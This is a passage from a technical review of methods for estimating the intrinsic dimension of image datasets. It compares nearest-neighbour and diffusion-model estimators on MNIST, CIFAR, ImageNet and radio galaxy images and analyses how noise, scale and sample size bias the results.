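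The main test used pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, made from 10 free inputs. As the number of pictures grew, the estimates settled around 10. This rules out one serious worry, that the complexity of pictures with 49,152 coordinates would skew the estimates. For some other classes, such as coffee, the estimates settled below 10. Pope and colleagues took this to mean that the coffee pictures do not vary in all ten directions. They may be right, but an estimator that runs too low would give the same result, since the number of inputs sets only an upper limit on the true dimension.

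Distance-based estimators are also fairly accurate at a cap of 10. Pope and colleagues tested higher caps in an appendix, using 10,000 basenji pictures for each.

| Free inputs | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

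The true dimension of a set of pictures cannot exceed the number of free inputs. With 10 or 20 neighbours, the estimate is above this limit, and so too high, for pictures with 4, 8 and 16 free inputs. It is below the limit for 32 inputs and about 32 for both 64 and 128. At this sample size, an estimate of 32 could therefore mean a true dimension of 64, 128 or more.

The generator may make little use of some of its inputs, which would lower the true dimension of the pictures. But a shortage of data would be enough to explain the plateau. In the benchmark of Yeats and colleagues, the same estimator returned between 43 and 50 for an artificial sheet with a true dimension of 128.

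The estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10 is in the range where estimates in the basenji test still rise with the cap. The estimates for MS-COCO (37) and ImageNet (43) are above the highest estimate in that test. Those datasets are larger, which raises the plateau somewhat, but the test gives no evidence that the estimator can distinguish a dimension of 43 from one of 150.

Pope and colleagues also tested the estimates more directly, by adding random noise with a known number of independent directions to the CIFAR-10 images, so that the true dimension was at least that number. With 256 directions of noise, the estimates were 19.7 at $k=3$ and 27.6 at $k=5$, compared with 13 and 21 for the clean images. With 2,560 directions, they were 136 and 197. The estimates rose with the true dimension but were only about a tenth of it or less. Pope and colleagues had expected such low estimates, because the noise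 varies less than the images in many directions and the dataset is small.

### Why the estimates rise with k

The published ranges are wide mainly because the estimates at $k=3$ are so low. Pope and colleagues attribute the rise to an upward bias that grows with $k$. But under the Poisson model, averaging the inverses gives the same expected result at every $k$, and the basenji pictures with two free inputs suggest a simpler cause. Their estimates were 1.1, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0 at $k = 3, 4, 5$ and $10$, which is very close to

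$$2.2 \times \frac{k-2}{k-1}.$$

This is the pattern that would result from dividing by $k-2$, the correction for an estimate at a single point, and then averaging the inverses. The formula in the paper divides by $k-1$, so the explanation is an inference from the numbers, but it fits the other datasets too. Undoing the factor doubles the estimates at $k=3$ and raises those at $k=20$ by about 6%:

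| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 27 |
| ImageNet | 52 | 51 | 48 | 45 |

The estimates no longer rise with $k$. Those for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are almost flat, and those for ImageNet now decline, as one would expect if larger neighbourhoods made the underestimation worse. If the inference is right, the lower ends of the published ranges (7, 13 and 26) result from the divisor rather than from the images.

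### Other estimators on the same images

Pope and colleagues also tried TwoNN, GeoMLE and a graph-distance method as alternatives. GeoMLE computes the MLE estimate for neighbourhoods of different sizes and uses a regression to correct for curvature and uneven density. The graph-distance method measures distances along a network of nearest neighbours, as Isomap does, and compares their distribution with that on spheres of different dimensions.

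| Estimator | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, k = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Graph distance | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

For CIFAR-10 the estimates range from 7 to 96. Pope and colleagues preferred the MLE because, on the basenji pictures with 10 free inputs, the GeoMLE and TwoNN estimates were far too high and the graph-distance estimate was far too low. They also thought it implausible that MNIST had a higher dimension than CIFAR-100, as the TwoNN estimates implied.

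An estimate well above a known upper bound is certainly wrong, so the objection to GeoMLE is fair at low dimensions. But GeoMLE estimated the dimension of high-dimensional cubes well, and the MLE fails at high dimensions. The choice between 21 and 96 for CIFAR-10 therefore depends on whether its true dimension is low, which is what the estimates were supposed to determine.

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on a simpler dataset, 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1.

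| Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|
| TLE | 7.92 |
| MADA | 8.67 |
| MLE | 8.97 |
| Wasserstein | 9.49 |
| DANCo (from earlier studies) | 9.98 |
| TwoNN | 12.98 |
| Local PCA | 15.41 |
| CA-PCA | 84.66 |

TLE and MADA are also nearest-neighbour methods. The estimate of 85 comes from CA-PCA. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux attribute this value to a build-up of small variances, which also distorted CA-PCA's estimate for the face images with three known parameters.

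The survey judges the other methods by an expected range of 8 to 11 for this digit. That range is itself an estimate, since nobody has counted the independent ways a handwritten 1 can vary. Most of the methods that agree with it rely on distances to nearest neighbours, and they underestimated high dimensions in the survey's simulations. Their agreement is weak evidence for the range, because they could share the same error.

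### Correcting for contrast

Huang and colleagues used DANCo, which matches the distances and angles between neighbours to those in simulated balls. Because differences in contrast distort the angles, they also ran an adjusted version that compares the spread of the angles but not their average.

They then repeated both measurements after normalising the contrast of each image by subtracting the mean of its pixel values and dividing by their standard deviation. The table shows the results for six classes.

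| Class | Images | DANCo, raw | Adjusted, raw | DANCo, normalised | Adjusted, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 | 1,010 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| MNIST 7 | 1,028 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10 bird | 5,000 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 28.2 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10 cat | 5,000 | 21.2 | 32.8 | 30.6 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet koala | 547 | 24.9 | 45.0 | 72.2 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet butterfly | 648 | 28.1 | 58.8 | 85.2 | 104.0 |

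The digits have nearly the same estimates in all four columns. The koala photographs have an estimated dimension of 24.9 or 45.0 as raw pixels, depending on the treatment of angles, and about 70 after normalisation.

Normalising contrast cannot raise the true dimension of the koala images, because it is a smooth operation on any image that is not a single flat colour. It removes up to two directions of variation, overall brightness and overall contrast. Since the estimates are higher after normalisation, either the raw estimates are too low or the normalised ones are too high.

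The simulations of Huang and colleagues suggest that the raw DANCo estimate for the koalas is too low. In their simulated 70-dimensional data, the points' distances from the centre varied widely, and dividing out this variation raised the DANCo estimate from 22.8 to 71.9. The rise for the koalas was similar, from 24.9 to 72.2.

The simulations do not explain why the adjusted estimate for the koalas rose from 45 to 70, since the adjusted estimates for the artificial points stayed between 62 and 74 however much the distances varied. One possible reason for the rise is that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies sensor noise and fine texture in low-contrast photographs, which adds directions of variation at the scale being measured. With only 547 koalas, the result also depends heavily on whether the simulated balls resemble the real data. The estimate of 70 is stronger evidence that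 25 is too low than that the dimension is actually 70.

### The case for low values

Pope and colleagues support their estimates with an argument about learning. In theory, the number of examples a learner needs can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Yet neural networks learn complicated class boundaries from a few hundred or a few thousand images per class, and image generators learn from a few thousand in all, so the images must have a very low dimension.

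The argument is less conclusive than it sounds. To illustrate how the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension, Pope and colleagues point out that sampling only the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube takes $2^d$ points. By that count, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would suffice for 15 dimensions and ImageNet's 1.28 million for 20. But their estimates at $k=10$ are 25 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet, and covering the corners of a 43-dimensional cube would take almost nine trillion images. Networks must therefore benefit from something besides low dimension, such as the smoothness of the functions they learn, and that might also let them learn from data of higher dimension.

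Ong and colleagues' estimator gave higher values than TwoNN and Gride for MNIST digits and CIFAR-100, and they attribute the gap to underestimation by the older methods. To compare the MNIST estimates, they trained autoencoders, which compress each image into $B$ numbers and then reconstruct it, with $B$ between 13 and 31. Reconstruction error averaged 0.0143 when $B$ matched the TwoNN estimate and 0.0119 when it matched their own. Larger values of $B$ did not reduce the error further.

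They regard this as strong evidence for their estimates. It does show that a code with about as many numbers as their estimated dimension captures most of what such a network can reconstruct. But the error may stop falling because the network can do no better, and faint variations in the strokes add little to the squared error even if they are independent directions. A code can also need more numbers than the dimension. A circle has dimension 1, but no continuous code with a single number can tell all its points apart.

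Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make the most explicit claim that there are enough images, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They study adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They find that the images a standard classifier confidently labels "cat" fill nearly all 3,072 dimensions of the CIFAR-10 image space, while real cat photographs have a low dimension. TwoNN estimated the dimension of real photographs at about 20 for each CIFAR-10 class and about 45 for LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms.

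Salvatore and colleagues also report the participation ratio, which they compute from the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal components:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio was about 10 for CIFAR-10 classes and about 20 for ImageNet classes. It equals the number of components when all the variances are equal, but it gives little weight to directions in which the data vary slightly. If 10 directions have variance 1 and another 1,000 have variance 0.001, the participation ratio is about 12, although the data vary in 1,010 directions. A low value therefore means that a few directions account for most of the variance, and the intrinsic dimension can still be high.

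Salvatore and colleagues accept that TwoNN underestimates the dimension unless the sample grows exponentially with it, and they treat their estimates for the classifier's images as lower bounds. They argue that their samples of natural photographs are large enough, because the estimates for photographs level off as the sample grows, while those for the classifier's images are still rising at a million samples.

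Checking whether an estimate levels off as the sample grows is a weak test in high dimensions, because estimates rise so slowly there. On a 50-dimensional sphere, ten times as many points would raise the estimate by only about 2. A CIFAR-10 class has just 6,000 images, so the sample size can't be varied enough to show such a trend easily. A TwoNN estimate of 20 from a few thousand images is also unlikely to mean that the images have 20 dimensions, since in the survey by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, TwoNN gave less than 20 even on an evenly filled 20-dimensional ball.

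The fitting procedure matters as well. Using TwoNN on CIFAR-10 cats, Salvatore and colleagues estimated 21 dimensions when they kept every distance ratio except the largest, while Huang and colleagues discarded more of the large ratios and estimated 26.1. Pope and colleagues had earlier estimated 11 for all of CIFAR-10. The explanation of adversarial examples does not depend on which estimate is right, since a set of more than 3,000 dimensions would be far larger than the set of real photographs even if the latter had 150.

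Noise can also make the estimates too high. Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026), in *3L-D*, filmed scale models of landscapes and streets from identical positions under six levels of light. In good light, TwoNN gave a dimension of about 3.1 and the MLE about 2.2. In the darkest setting the estimates were 31 to 36, although the scenes had not changed, and the researchers attribute the increase to sensor noise. They rely mainly on the changes between light levels, because both estimators are sensitive to noise and tend to underestimate high dimensions.

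## Measuring image datasets with generative models

Estimators based on generative models give much higher dimensions for the same images. For MNIST, they give values between about 130 and 182, while the MLE estimator gives 13 or 14. Absolute estimates are available for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), and individual ImageNet photographs at stated noise scales. For CIFAR-10, SVHN and high-resolution photographs, the estimates only rank images from simple to complex.

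### Handwritten digits

Stanczuk and colleagues applied their normal bundle estimator to MNIST and ran other methods on the same images for comparison. The estimator counts the directions perpendicular to the data and subtracts that number from the ambient dimension.

| Method | Estimate for MNIST |
|---|---|
| MLE, 20 neighbours | 13.3 |
| MLE, 5 neighbours | 14.1 |
| Local PCA | 38 |
| Normal bundle | 152 |
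| ID-NF | 182 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 706 |

After correction for the divisor, the MLE values are close to those of Pope and colleagues. Probabilistic PCA, the linear method that overestimated the dimension of the blob images about tenfold, estimates 706 dimensions out of 784 for the digits because the set of digit images curves through most of pixel space.

ID-NF and the normal bundle estimator agree only loosely, since their results differ by 30. ID-NF also returned 56 for blob images with a true dimension of 100. If it underestimated MNIST as badly, the true dimension would be above 300.

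The estimates also vary between digits:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 113 | 66 | 131 | 120 | 107 | 129 | 126 | 100 | 148 | 152 |

Stanczuk and colleagues estimate a higher dimension for the digit 9 than for the digit 1, which they attribute to the 9's greater geometric complexity. Distance-based methods mostly estimate 8 to 13 dimensions for the digit 1, so the two approaches give different results even for a single pen stroke.

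### The highest estimate and the largest drop

Each figure in the table of digits is the highest estimate from several images of that digit, and 152 is the highest of all. The ten figures average 119, so the estimate for a typical MNIST image must be lower than 119. Taking the highest value makes sense if errors only lower the estimates, as uneven density does, but errors in the network can also raise them. If the estimates scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of 100 estimates would be about 25 too high on average.

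On artificial data the estimates evidently varied little, because the highest were never more than 2 above the true dimension. But each of those datasets had the same dimension throughout, and MNIST does not seem to. The figure of 152 describes the most complex image of a 9 in the sample and is a poor guide to the dataset as a whole.

The other choice is where to cut the list of singular values. Stanczuk and colleagues cut at the largest drop between neighbouring values and report that the right place is usually clear by eye. Kamkari and colleagues got very different results with this rule on artificial data. They sampled a million points from sets of known dimension, trained fully connected diffusion models on them, and ran the normal bundle estimator with this rule and with a second one, which raises a threshold step by step and looks for a range where the estimate stays nearly constant.

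| Data | True dimension | Normal bundle, largest drop | Normal bundle, threshold | FLIPD | LIDL | MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 100 coordinates | 10 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Flat, 1,000 coordinates | 100 | 1,000 | 163 | 136 | 113 | 28 |
| Flat, 800 coordinates | 200 | 800 | 207 | 212 | 256 | 41 |
| Curved, 1,000 coordinates | 500 | 1,000 | 552 | 583 | 841 | 64 |

When the cut was placed at the largest drop in the singular values, the estimator returned the ambient dimension in three of the four cases. Kamkari and colleagues explain that a few singular values are sometimes far larger than the rest, so the largest drop comes near the top of the list and the method finds hardly any perpendicular directions. The MNIST estimates are far below 784, so they do not show this failure in its extreme form. But the same model gave 800 or 207 depending on the cut, so estimates from this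 method should be reported with their singular values.

The table's 100-dimensional set, which lies in 1,000 coordinates, has proportions similar to those proposed for MNIST. All the model-based methods overestimated its dimension, and the MLE greatly underestimated it. An MNIST estimate near 150 could therefore come from data with a true dimension of about 100. It seems unlikely to come from data of dimension 13, because on the 10-dimensional set every model-based method except the largest-drop version was within 2 of the true dimension.

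### The check against autoencoders

To choose between estimates of 13 and 152 for MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths on the dataset. They plotted the reconstruction error against code length and marked each method's estimate on the curve. The error was still falling steeply at the MLE and local PCA estimates, and it flattened around the normal bundle and ID-NF estimates. They concluded that the MLE underestimates the dimension of MNIST, and that the values Pope and colleagues published for other image datasets need careful interpretation.

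The argument would be strong for an ideal autoencoder, one with unlimited capacity and perfect training. A continuous code needs at least $d$ numbers to reconstruct a $d$-dimensional manifold exactly. Hassler Whitney proved that any smooth $d$-dimensional manifold fits into a space of $2d$ dimensions without crossing itself, so $2d$ numbers are always enough. If MNIST were a single manifold of dimension 13, an ideal autoencoder would reach zero error with at most 26 numbers, so its error could not still be falling steeply at 38.

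Real autoencoders can need a code with many more numbers than the dimension of the data. For example, the curve from the first section has dimension 1 but winds through 100 dimensions. A linear autoencoder, which is equivalent to PCA, leaves $(100 - B)\%$ of the curve's variance unexplained when its code has $B$ numbers, so its error falls in a straight line and reaches zero only at $B = 100$. A trained nonlinear network lies between the linear and the ideal case, so a steep fall in error at $B = 13$ may reflect the limits of the network rather than the dimension of the data.

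The plateau can also come too early, since faint variations add little to the squared error. A smooth curve has no exact point where it becomes flat, so the reader has to judge where the plateau begins.

When Ong and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same digits, the error stopped improving at codes of no more than 31 numbers, and they took this as support for an estimate in that range. The two teams used the same kind of check to support dimensions that differ by a factor of about five. The code length at which the error stops improving depends on the network and its training at least as much as on the data.

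Tempczyk and colleagues defend their own high MNIST values in a similar way. They cite a 2018 experiment by Cavallari and colleagues, in which a classifier recognised digits best when given autoencoder codes of more than 100 numbers. They accept that such codes are not ideal, and take the result only as a sign that the true dimension is higher than the older estimates. The result is weak evidence even for that, because a classifier can benefit from redundant coordinates that make the classes easier to separate. In principle, a single number, the digit itself, would be enough for the task.

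### LIDL on images

Tempczyk and colleagues applied LIDL, which estimates dimension from how fast the log density falls as noise increases, to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the celebrity faces of CelebA. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, at each noise scale. They report higher estimates for MNIST than Pope and colleagues did, but they show their results as distributions over images and give no single value for any of the three datasets.

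The average dimension that LIDL estimates depends on the range of noise scales, so choosing one average would be arbitrary. Flows need continuous data, so developers train them on pixels with uniform noise added, as wide as one step of brightness. At very small noise scales, LIDL counts this uniform noise and returns nearly the number of pixels. At very large scales, it returns nearly zero.

The order of the images is more stable. Tempczyk and colleagues ranked the images twice, using a separate group of four noise scales each time, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 80 to 90% of image pairs (chance would give 50%). On MNIST, they also trained variational autoencoders, a probabilistic type of autoencoder, with codes of 50 and 150 numbers. LIDL's estimate for an image had a correlation above 0.7 with the image's reconstruction error.

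### FLIPD and the choice of network

Kamkari and colleagues first used FLIPD with fully connected networks, in which every unit in the first layer receives all the pixels. For each image, they computed estimates at a range of noise levels and took the value at the knee of the resulting curve. These values averaged about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST.

FLIPD gives higher values than the normal bundle method on a like-for-like basis. Its figure of 130 is an average over images, while the normal bundle estimate of 152 is a maximum. The normal bundle estimates for the ten separate digits, also maxima, average 119.

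Fully connected networks generate poor pictures when trained on more complex images. Kamkari and colleagues therefore switched to U-Nets, convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions, which produced much better pictures but worse dimension estimates. On all four datasets, including MNIST, the U-Net curves either had no knee or had one at a negative dimension.

FLIPD can be negative because small errors in the score shift it by many dimensions. In the earlier example of a 100-dimensional plane, a score that changes 4% too steeply across the perpendicular directions gives an estimate of $3{,}072 - 3{,}091 = -19$. A model with an error of this size can still generate good pictures, so good pictures do not guarantee a good estimate.

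The method's estimates depend on the network's architecture, which Kamkari and colleagues list as a limitation. They suspect that convolutional layers cause this dependence. They hypothesize that U-Nets are especially good at removing noise from fine detail and less good with broad patterns, whereas fully connected networks treat both alike, but they did not test this. The convergence proof by Leung and colleagues does not help to choose a network, because it assumes that the score function is known exactly.

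### Ranking images by complexity

Despite the trouble with U-Nets, Kamkari and colleagues defended FLIPD as a measure of relative complexity. Part of their evidence comes from artificial mixtures, including one whose components had 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in 800 coordinates. FLIPD's average error on that mixture was 14, but it ranked the points perfectly by dimension. However, points whose dimensions differ that much are easier to rank than two photographs, and these tests used fully connected networks rather than U-Nets.

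For real images, they compared the estimates with each image's PNG file size. PNG compresses images losslessly by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and storing the compressed differences, so plain pictures make small files. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. FLIPD and the normal bundle estimator used the same U-Nets.

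| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Normal bundle | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Expected simplex skewness | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Local PCA | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

FLIPD is the only method with a high correlation on all four datasets, although the normal bundle estimator does slightly better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. There is a good reason to expect some agreement. If an image can vary over a range of width $L$ in each of $d$ independent directions, recording its position to a precision of $\sigma$ takes about

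$$d \log_2 \frac{L}{\sigma}$$

bits. With 256 distinguishable steps in every direction, each additional dimension adds 8 bits.

By the same formula, file size is an imperfect reference because it depends on $L$ as well as $d$. Halving an image's contrast, for example, shortens the file without changing $d$. Contrast can also distort dimension estimates. When Tempczyk and colleagues used noise scales above 0.1 of the brightness range on Fashion-MNIST, LIDL assigned a dimension of about zero to a cluster of dark clothes, presumably because their variations were fainter than the noise. A method's estimates would therefore correlate with PNG size even if it responded only to contrast and fine texture.

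Kamkari and colleagues say that a perfect estimator need not reach a correlation of 1 with PNG. They found that U-Nets agreed with PNG more closely than fully connected networks did, probably because convolutions and PNG both work on differences between nearby pixels. The U-Nets' advantage may therefore come from a shared emphasis on fine detail. The correlation fell as the noise level rose, although the ranking still separated visibly simple pictures from complicated ones. A rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large.

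Kamkari and colleagues applied FLIPD to 1,600 high-resolution images from LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection, using Stable Diffusion, whose encoder compresses an image of 786,432 values to 16,384. They argue that the compression leaves the dimension unchanged because the encoder and decoder are continuous and nearly undo each other, but they did not check this. When they ranked the images by estimated dimension, the order seemed to follow the content of the scenes more than low-level detail such as colouring. However, they had chosen the noise level because it gave this kind of order, so the ranking is not independent evidence for the method.

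Dimension estimates can rank images usefully even when their absolute values are inaccurate. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, generated 128 pictures of hands and asked people to mark the ones with deformed, missing or extra fingers. They then estimated the dimension at each picture from the denoising loss. The malformed hands tended to have higher estimates, and at the best noise level the estimates separated malformed hands from correct ones better than two other filters did.

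Sobieski and colleagues interpret the estimate as the dimension of the set of pictures that the model can generate, which may differ from that of the real photographs. They say that generated hands vary in ways that real hands do not, such as in the number of fingers. The same kind of error in a model of MNIST would make the estimated dimension of the digits too high, and none of the tests on artificial data would reveal it.

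### Radio galaxies

In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025) applied the normal bundle estimator to a catalogue of radio sources that volunteers had classified. Each image has 72 by 72 pixels, or 5,184 coordinates. The researchers sorted the sources into eight groups by how unusual each one looked to a classifier trained on a smaller, labelled set of radio galaxies.

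Every local method gave higher estimates for less typical groups. With five neighbours, the MLE estimate rose from 9.2 in the most typical group to 40.0 in the least typical, and the local PCA estimate rose from 10.7 to 17.9. The diffusion estimates, which are reported only in plots, followed the same trend but were much higher. They also exceeded the published figures for natural images, including the 152 for MNIST.

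Font-Quer Roset and colleagues suggest that noise in radio observations may explain the high values. Their own check supported this only weakly, since the estimates were not strongly related to the signal-to-noise ratio.

The number of noisy copies is a more serious problem. The paper reports 328 copies per image, but the rule of four per coordinate would require 20,736. The estimated dimension is the number of coordinates, 5,184, minus the number of directions the scores span. The scores of 328 copies span at most 328 directions, so the estimate must be at least 4,856 for any image. Yet the paper also discusses galaxies with estimates below 100, which the procedure as described could not produce. The trend across groups, which the MLE and local PCA estimates share, is more credible than the absolute values.

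### Photographs with very different dimensions

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimated dimensions for individual ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels in greyscale. Their network learns both the log density of the noisy images and the score. They train it with the usual denoising objective and a second objective for how the density changes as the noise grows, which makes densities at different noise scales comparable.

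They define the effective dimension of an image $x$ at noise scale $\sigma$ as

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{E}_y\left\lVert x - \mathrm{E}[x \mid y]\right\rVert^2, \qquad y = x + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{E}[x \mid y]$ is the best possible reconstruction of the clean image from the noisy one. This equals the smallest possible denoising loss. They prove that it also equals $D$ plus the slope of the average log density against $\log\sigma$, so the denoising loss and LIDL's slope measure the same quantity if one averages the slope over noisy copies of the image. The averaging also means that, unlike FLIPD, the method does not evaluate the network at clean images.

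For noise with a standard deviation between about 0.00003 and 0.1 of the brightness range, the dimensions of the photographs took almost every value from near 0 to the maximum of 4,096. Pictures of a small object on a blank background had low dimensions even at small noise scales, while pictures full of dense texture had nearly full dimension even at fairly large ones. Guth and colleagues plot the average dimension of the test images against the noise scale, so they have no single figure to compare with the 43 that Pope and colleagues reported for ImageNet.

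Images with higher dimension tend to have lower probability density. The most and least probable test images differed in density by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. Raising an image's contrast lowered its density, while changing its brightness made little difference. Dense textures also lower an image's density.

To check the model, Guth and colleagues trained two copies on separate sets of 100,000 photographs. The two copies assigned nearly the same density to every image, so the results do not depend on which photographs the network was trained on. The researchers acknowledge that both copies could still share a bias, and they compared only the densities, not the dimensions. They consider the estimated dimensions too high to explain how networks learn from so few images, and suggest that photographs have some further regularity not yet described.

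Some of the noise scales are also smaller than the precision of the data. Pixel values come in steps of 1/256, which Guth and colleagues think limits the estimates to noise with a standard deviation above about 0.003. Near that scale, the dimension of some images briefly falls as the noise shrinks, as expected when the noise is fine enough to resolve the separate steps.

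## How noise and scale change the result

Sensor noise, rounding and compression push each recorded image slightly off the manifold, so a dataset fills a thin layer around it. An estimator counts the directions across this layer only if its scale is fine enough relative to the layer's thickness. The same images can therefore yield a dimension in the tens, the hundreds or the thousands, depending on the scale.

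### The thickness formula

Yeats and colleagues worked out this effect for the denoising loss, a diffusion model's squared error in predicting the noise added to an image. Suppose the data have $D$ coordinates and are scattered around a $d$-dimensional manifold, with a Gaussian spread of standard deviation $s$ in each of the $D-d$ directions perpendicular to it. The estimator adds noise $\sigma\varepsilon$, where each component of $\varepsilon$ has variance 1.

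Each of the $d$ directions along the manifold still contributes an expected squared error of 1, as it does without thickness.

In a perpendicular direction, the network receives $y = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the image's own displacement and has variance $s^2$. The best prediction of $\varepsilon$ is a fixed multiple of $y$:

$$\mathrm{E}[\varepsilon \mid y] = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2+s^2}\,y.$$

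It leaves an expected squared error of

$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2} = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

If $s = 0$, this is zero, as for the flat plane earlier. If $s$ is much larger than $\sigma$, the network can't separate the noise from the image's own displacement, and the error is close to 1, as it is along the manifold. Adding up all the directions gives

$$d + (D-d)\,\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

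An ideal network would have exactly this average loss. Real networks have a higher loss, so Yeats and colleagues state the formula as a lower bound. The formula holds under the same limits on $\sigma$ as the result for a manifold without thickness.

A hypothetical dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour images has brightness values from 0 to 1, a true dimension of 30 and a thickness of 0.01.

| Noise scale σ | Error per perpendicular direction | Estimated dimension |
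|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1,551 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 3,042 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the noise is ten times the thickness, which satisfies the rule of thumb in the LIDL paper. Each perpendicular direction then adds only 1% of a dimension to the estimate, but there are 3,042 of them, and together they double it. To bring the estimate within 3 dimensions of the true value, the noise must be about 32 times the thickness, or 224 times for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. With a thickness of 0.01, noise at 224 times the thickness is more than twice the brightness range and would hide the images too.

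A user who knows $s$ can solve the formula for $d$, but the solution is sensitive to errors in $s$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a 10% error in the thickness shifts $d$ by about 6.

FLIPD, which measures how fast the log density changes with noise, satisfies the same bound when averaged over noisy images. In practice, users evaluate it at the recorded image, which already lies off the manifold (by about 0.55 in this example). For a Gaussian layer, that displacement raises FLIPD's typical value to 90 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 2,310 at $\sigma = 0.01$.

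### Stable Diffusion 3.5

Yeats and colleagues also tried both estimators on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that works on compressed codes of 16,384 numbers. They generated 500 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels from the prompt "a photo of a cat" and plotted estimates for 100 of them at a range of noise scales. The codes filled most of the 16,384 dimensions at low noise but looked like a single point, with dimension zero, at high noise. The two estimators' results were highly correlated, and FLIPD's were higher on average at every noise scale, as the thickness calculation would predict.

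The fall to zero at high noise would happen with any data. This model's input is $(1-\sigma)x + \sigma\varepsilon$, so as $\sigma$ approaches 1, the input becomes almost pure noise and the network only has to output that noise.

The low-noise result describes compressed codes of generated images, not photographs. The generator builds each code from 16,384 random numbers, and nothing in that process forces it to use fewer independent directions. Yeats and colleagues note that the estimates are below 8.4% of the number of pixel values, but the length of the code guarantees this, because an ideal network could not return more than 16,384 however much the images varied.

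They repeated the experiment with Stable Diffusion 2, an older model, on 512 by 512 pixel images. The estimators again agreed on which images had the higher dimension, but FLIPD gave negative values at the higher noise scales.

### Distances between images as a scale

In distance-based methods, the distance to a point's neighbours plays the role of the noise scale. Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ moves a point about $\sigma\sqrt d$ along a $d$-dimensional manifold, so neighbours at distance $r$ correspond to a noise scale of roughly $r/\sqrt d$.

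Two 32 × 32 colour photographs whose pixel values differ by a tenth of the brightness range are $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ apart. If they are neighbours in a 30-dimensional set, the matching noise scale is about $5.5/\sqrt{30} \approx 1$, ten times the coarsest scale in the table above. This difference in scale could explain much of the gap between the two families of estimates.

Thickness hardly matters at such distances unless the noise is strong. Noise of standard deviation $s$ in both photographs adds about $2Ds^2$ to the squared distance $r^2$ between them. For $s = 0.01$ it adds 0.6 to an $r^2$ of 31. Adding the same amount to every squared distance makes the distances more nearly equal, which multiplies the estimated dimension by about $1 + 2Ds^2/r^2$. An estimate of 30 becomes 30.6 with $s = 0.01$ and 45 with $s = 0.05$, as in a photograph taken in poor light.

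*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) points out that the number of neighbours, $k$, also sets the scale. But in $d$ dimensions the radius of a neighbourhood grows only as $k^{1/d}$. Going from 3 neighbours to 20 multiplies the radius by 2.6 in two dimensions, but increases it by only 6.5% in 30 dimensions and 2% in 100. Varying $k$ on photographs therefore covers only a small part of the range of scales.

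More data make the scale finer, which can raise the estimate. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which introduced TwoNN, gives the example of a noisy plane whose estimated dimension rises with the sample size. Tempczyk and colleagues found that, on a rectangle with sides of 0.1 and 0.01, most distance-based methods also gave different dimensions for different sample sizes, while LIDL, whose noise scale the user fixes, gave stable ones. In 30 dimensions, however, halving the distance between neighbours takes $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as many images, so no image collection is large enough for distance-based methods to reach fine scales.

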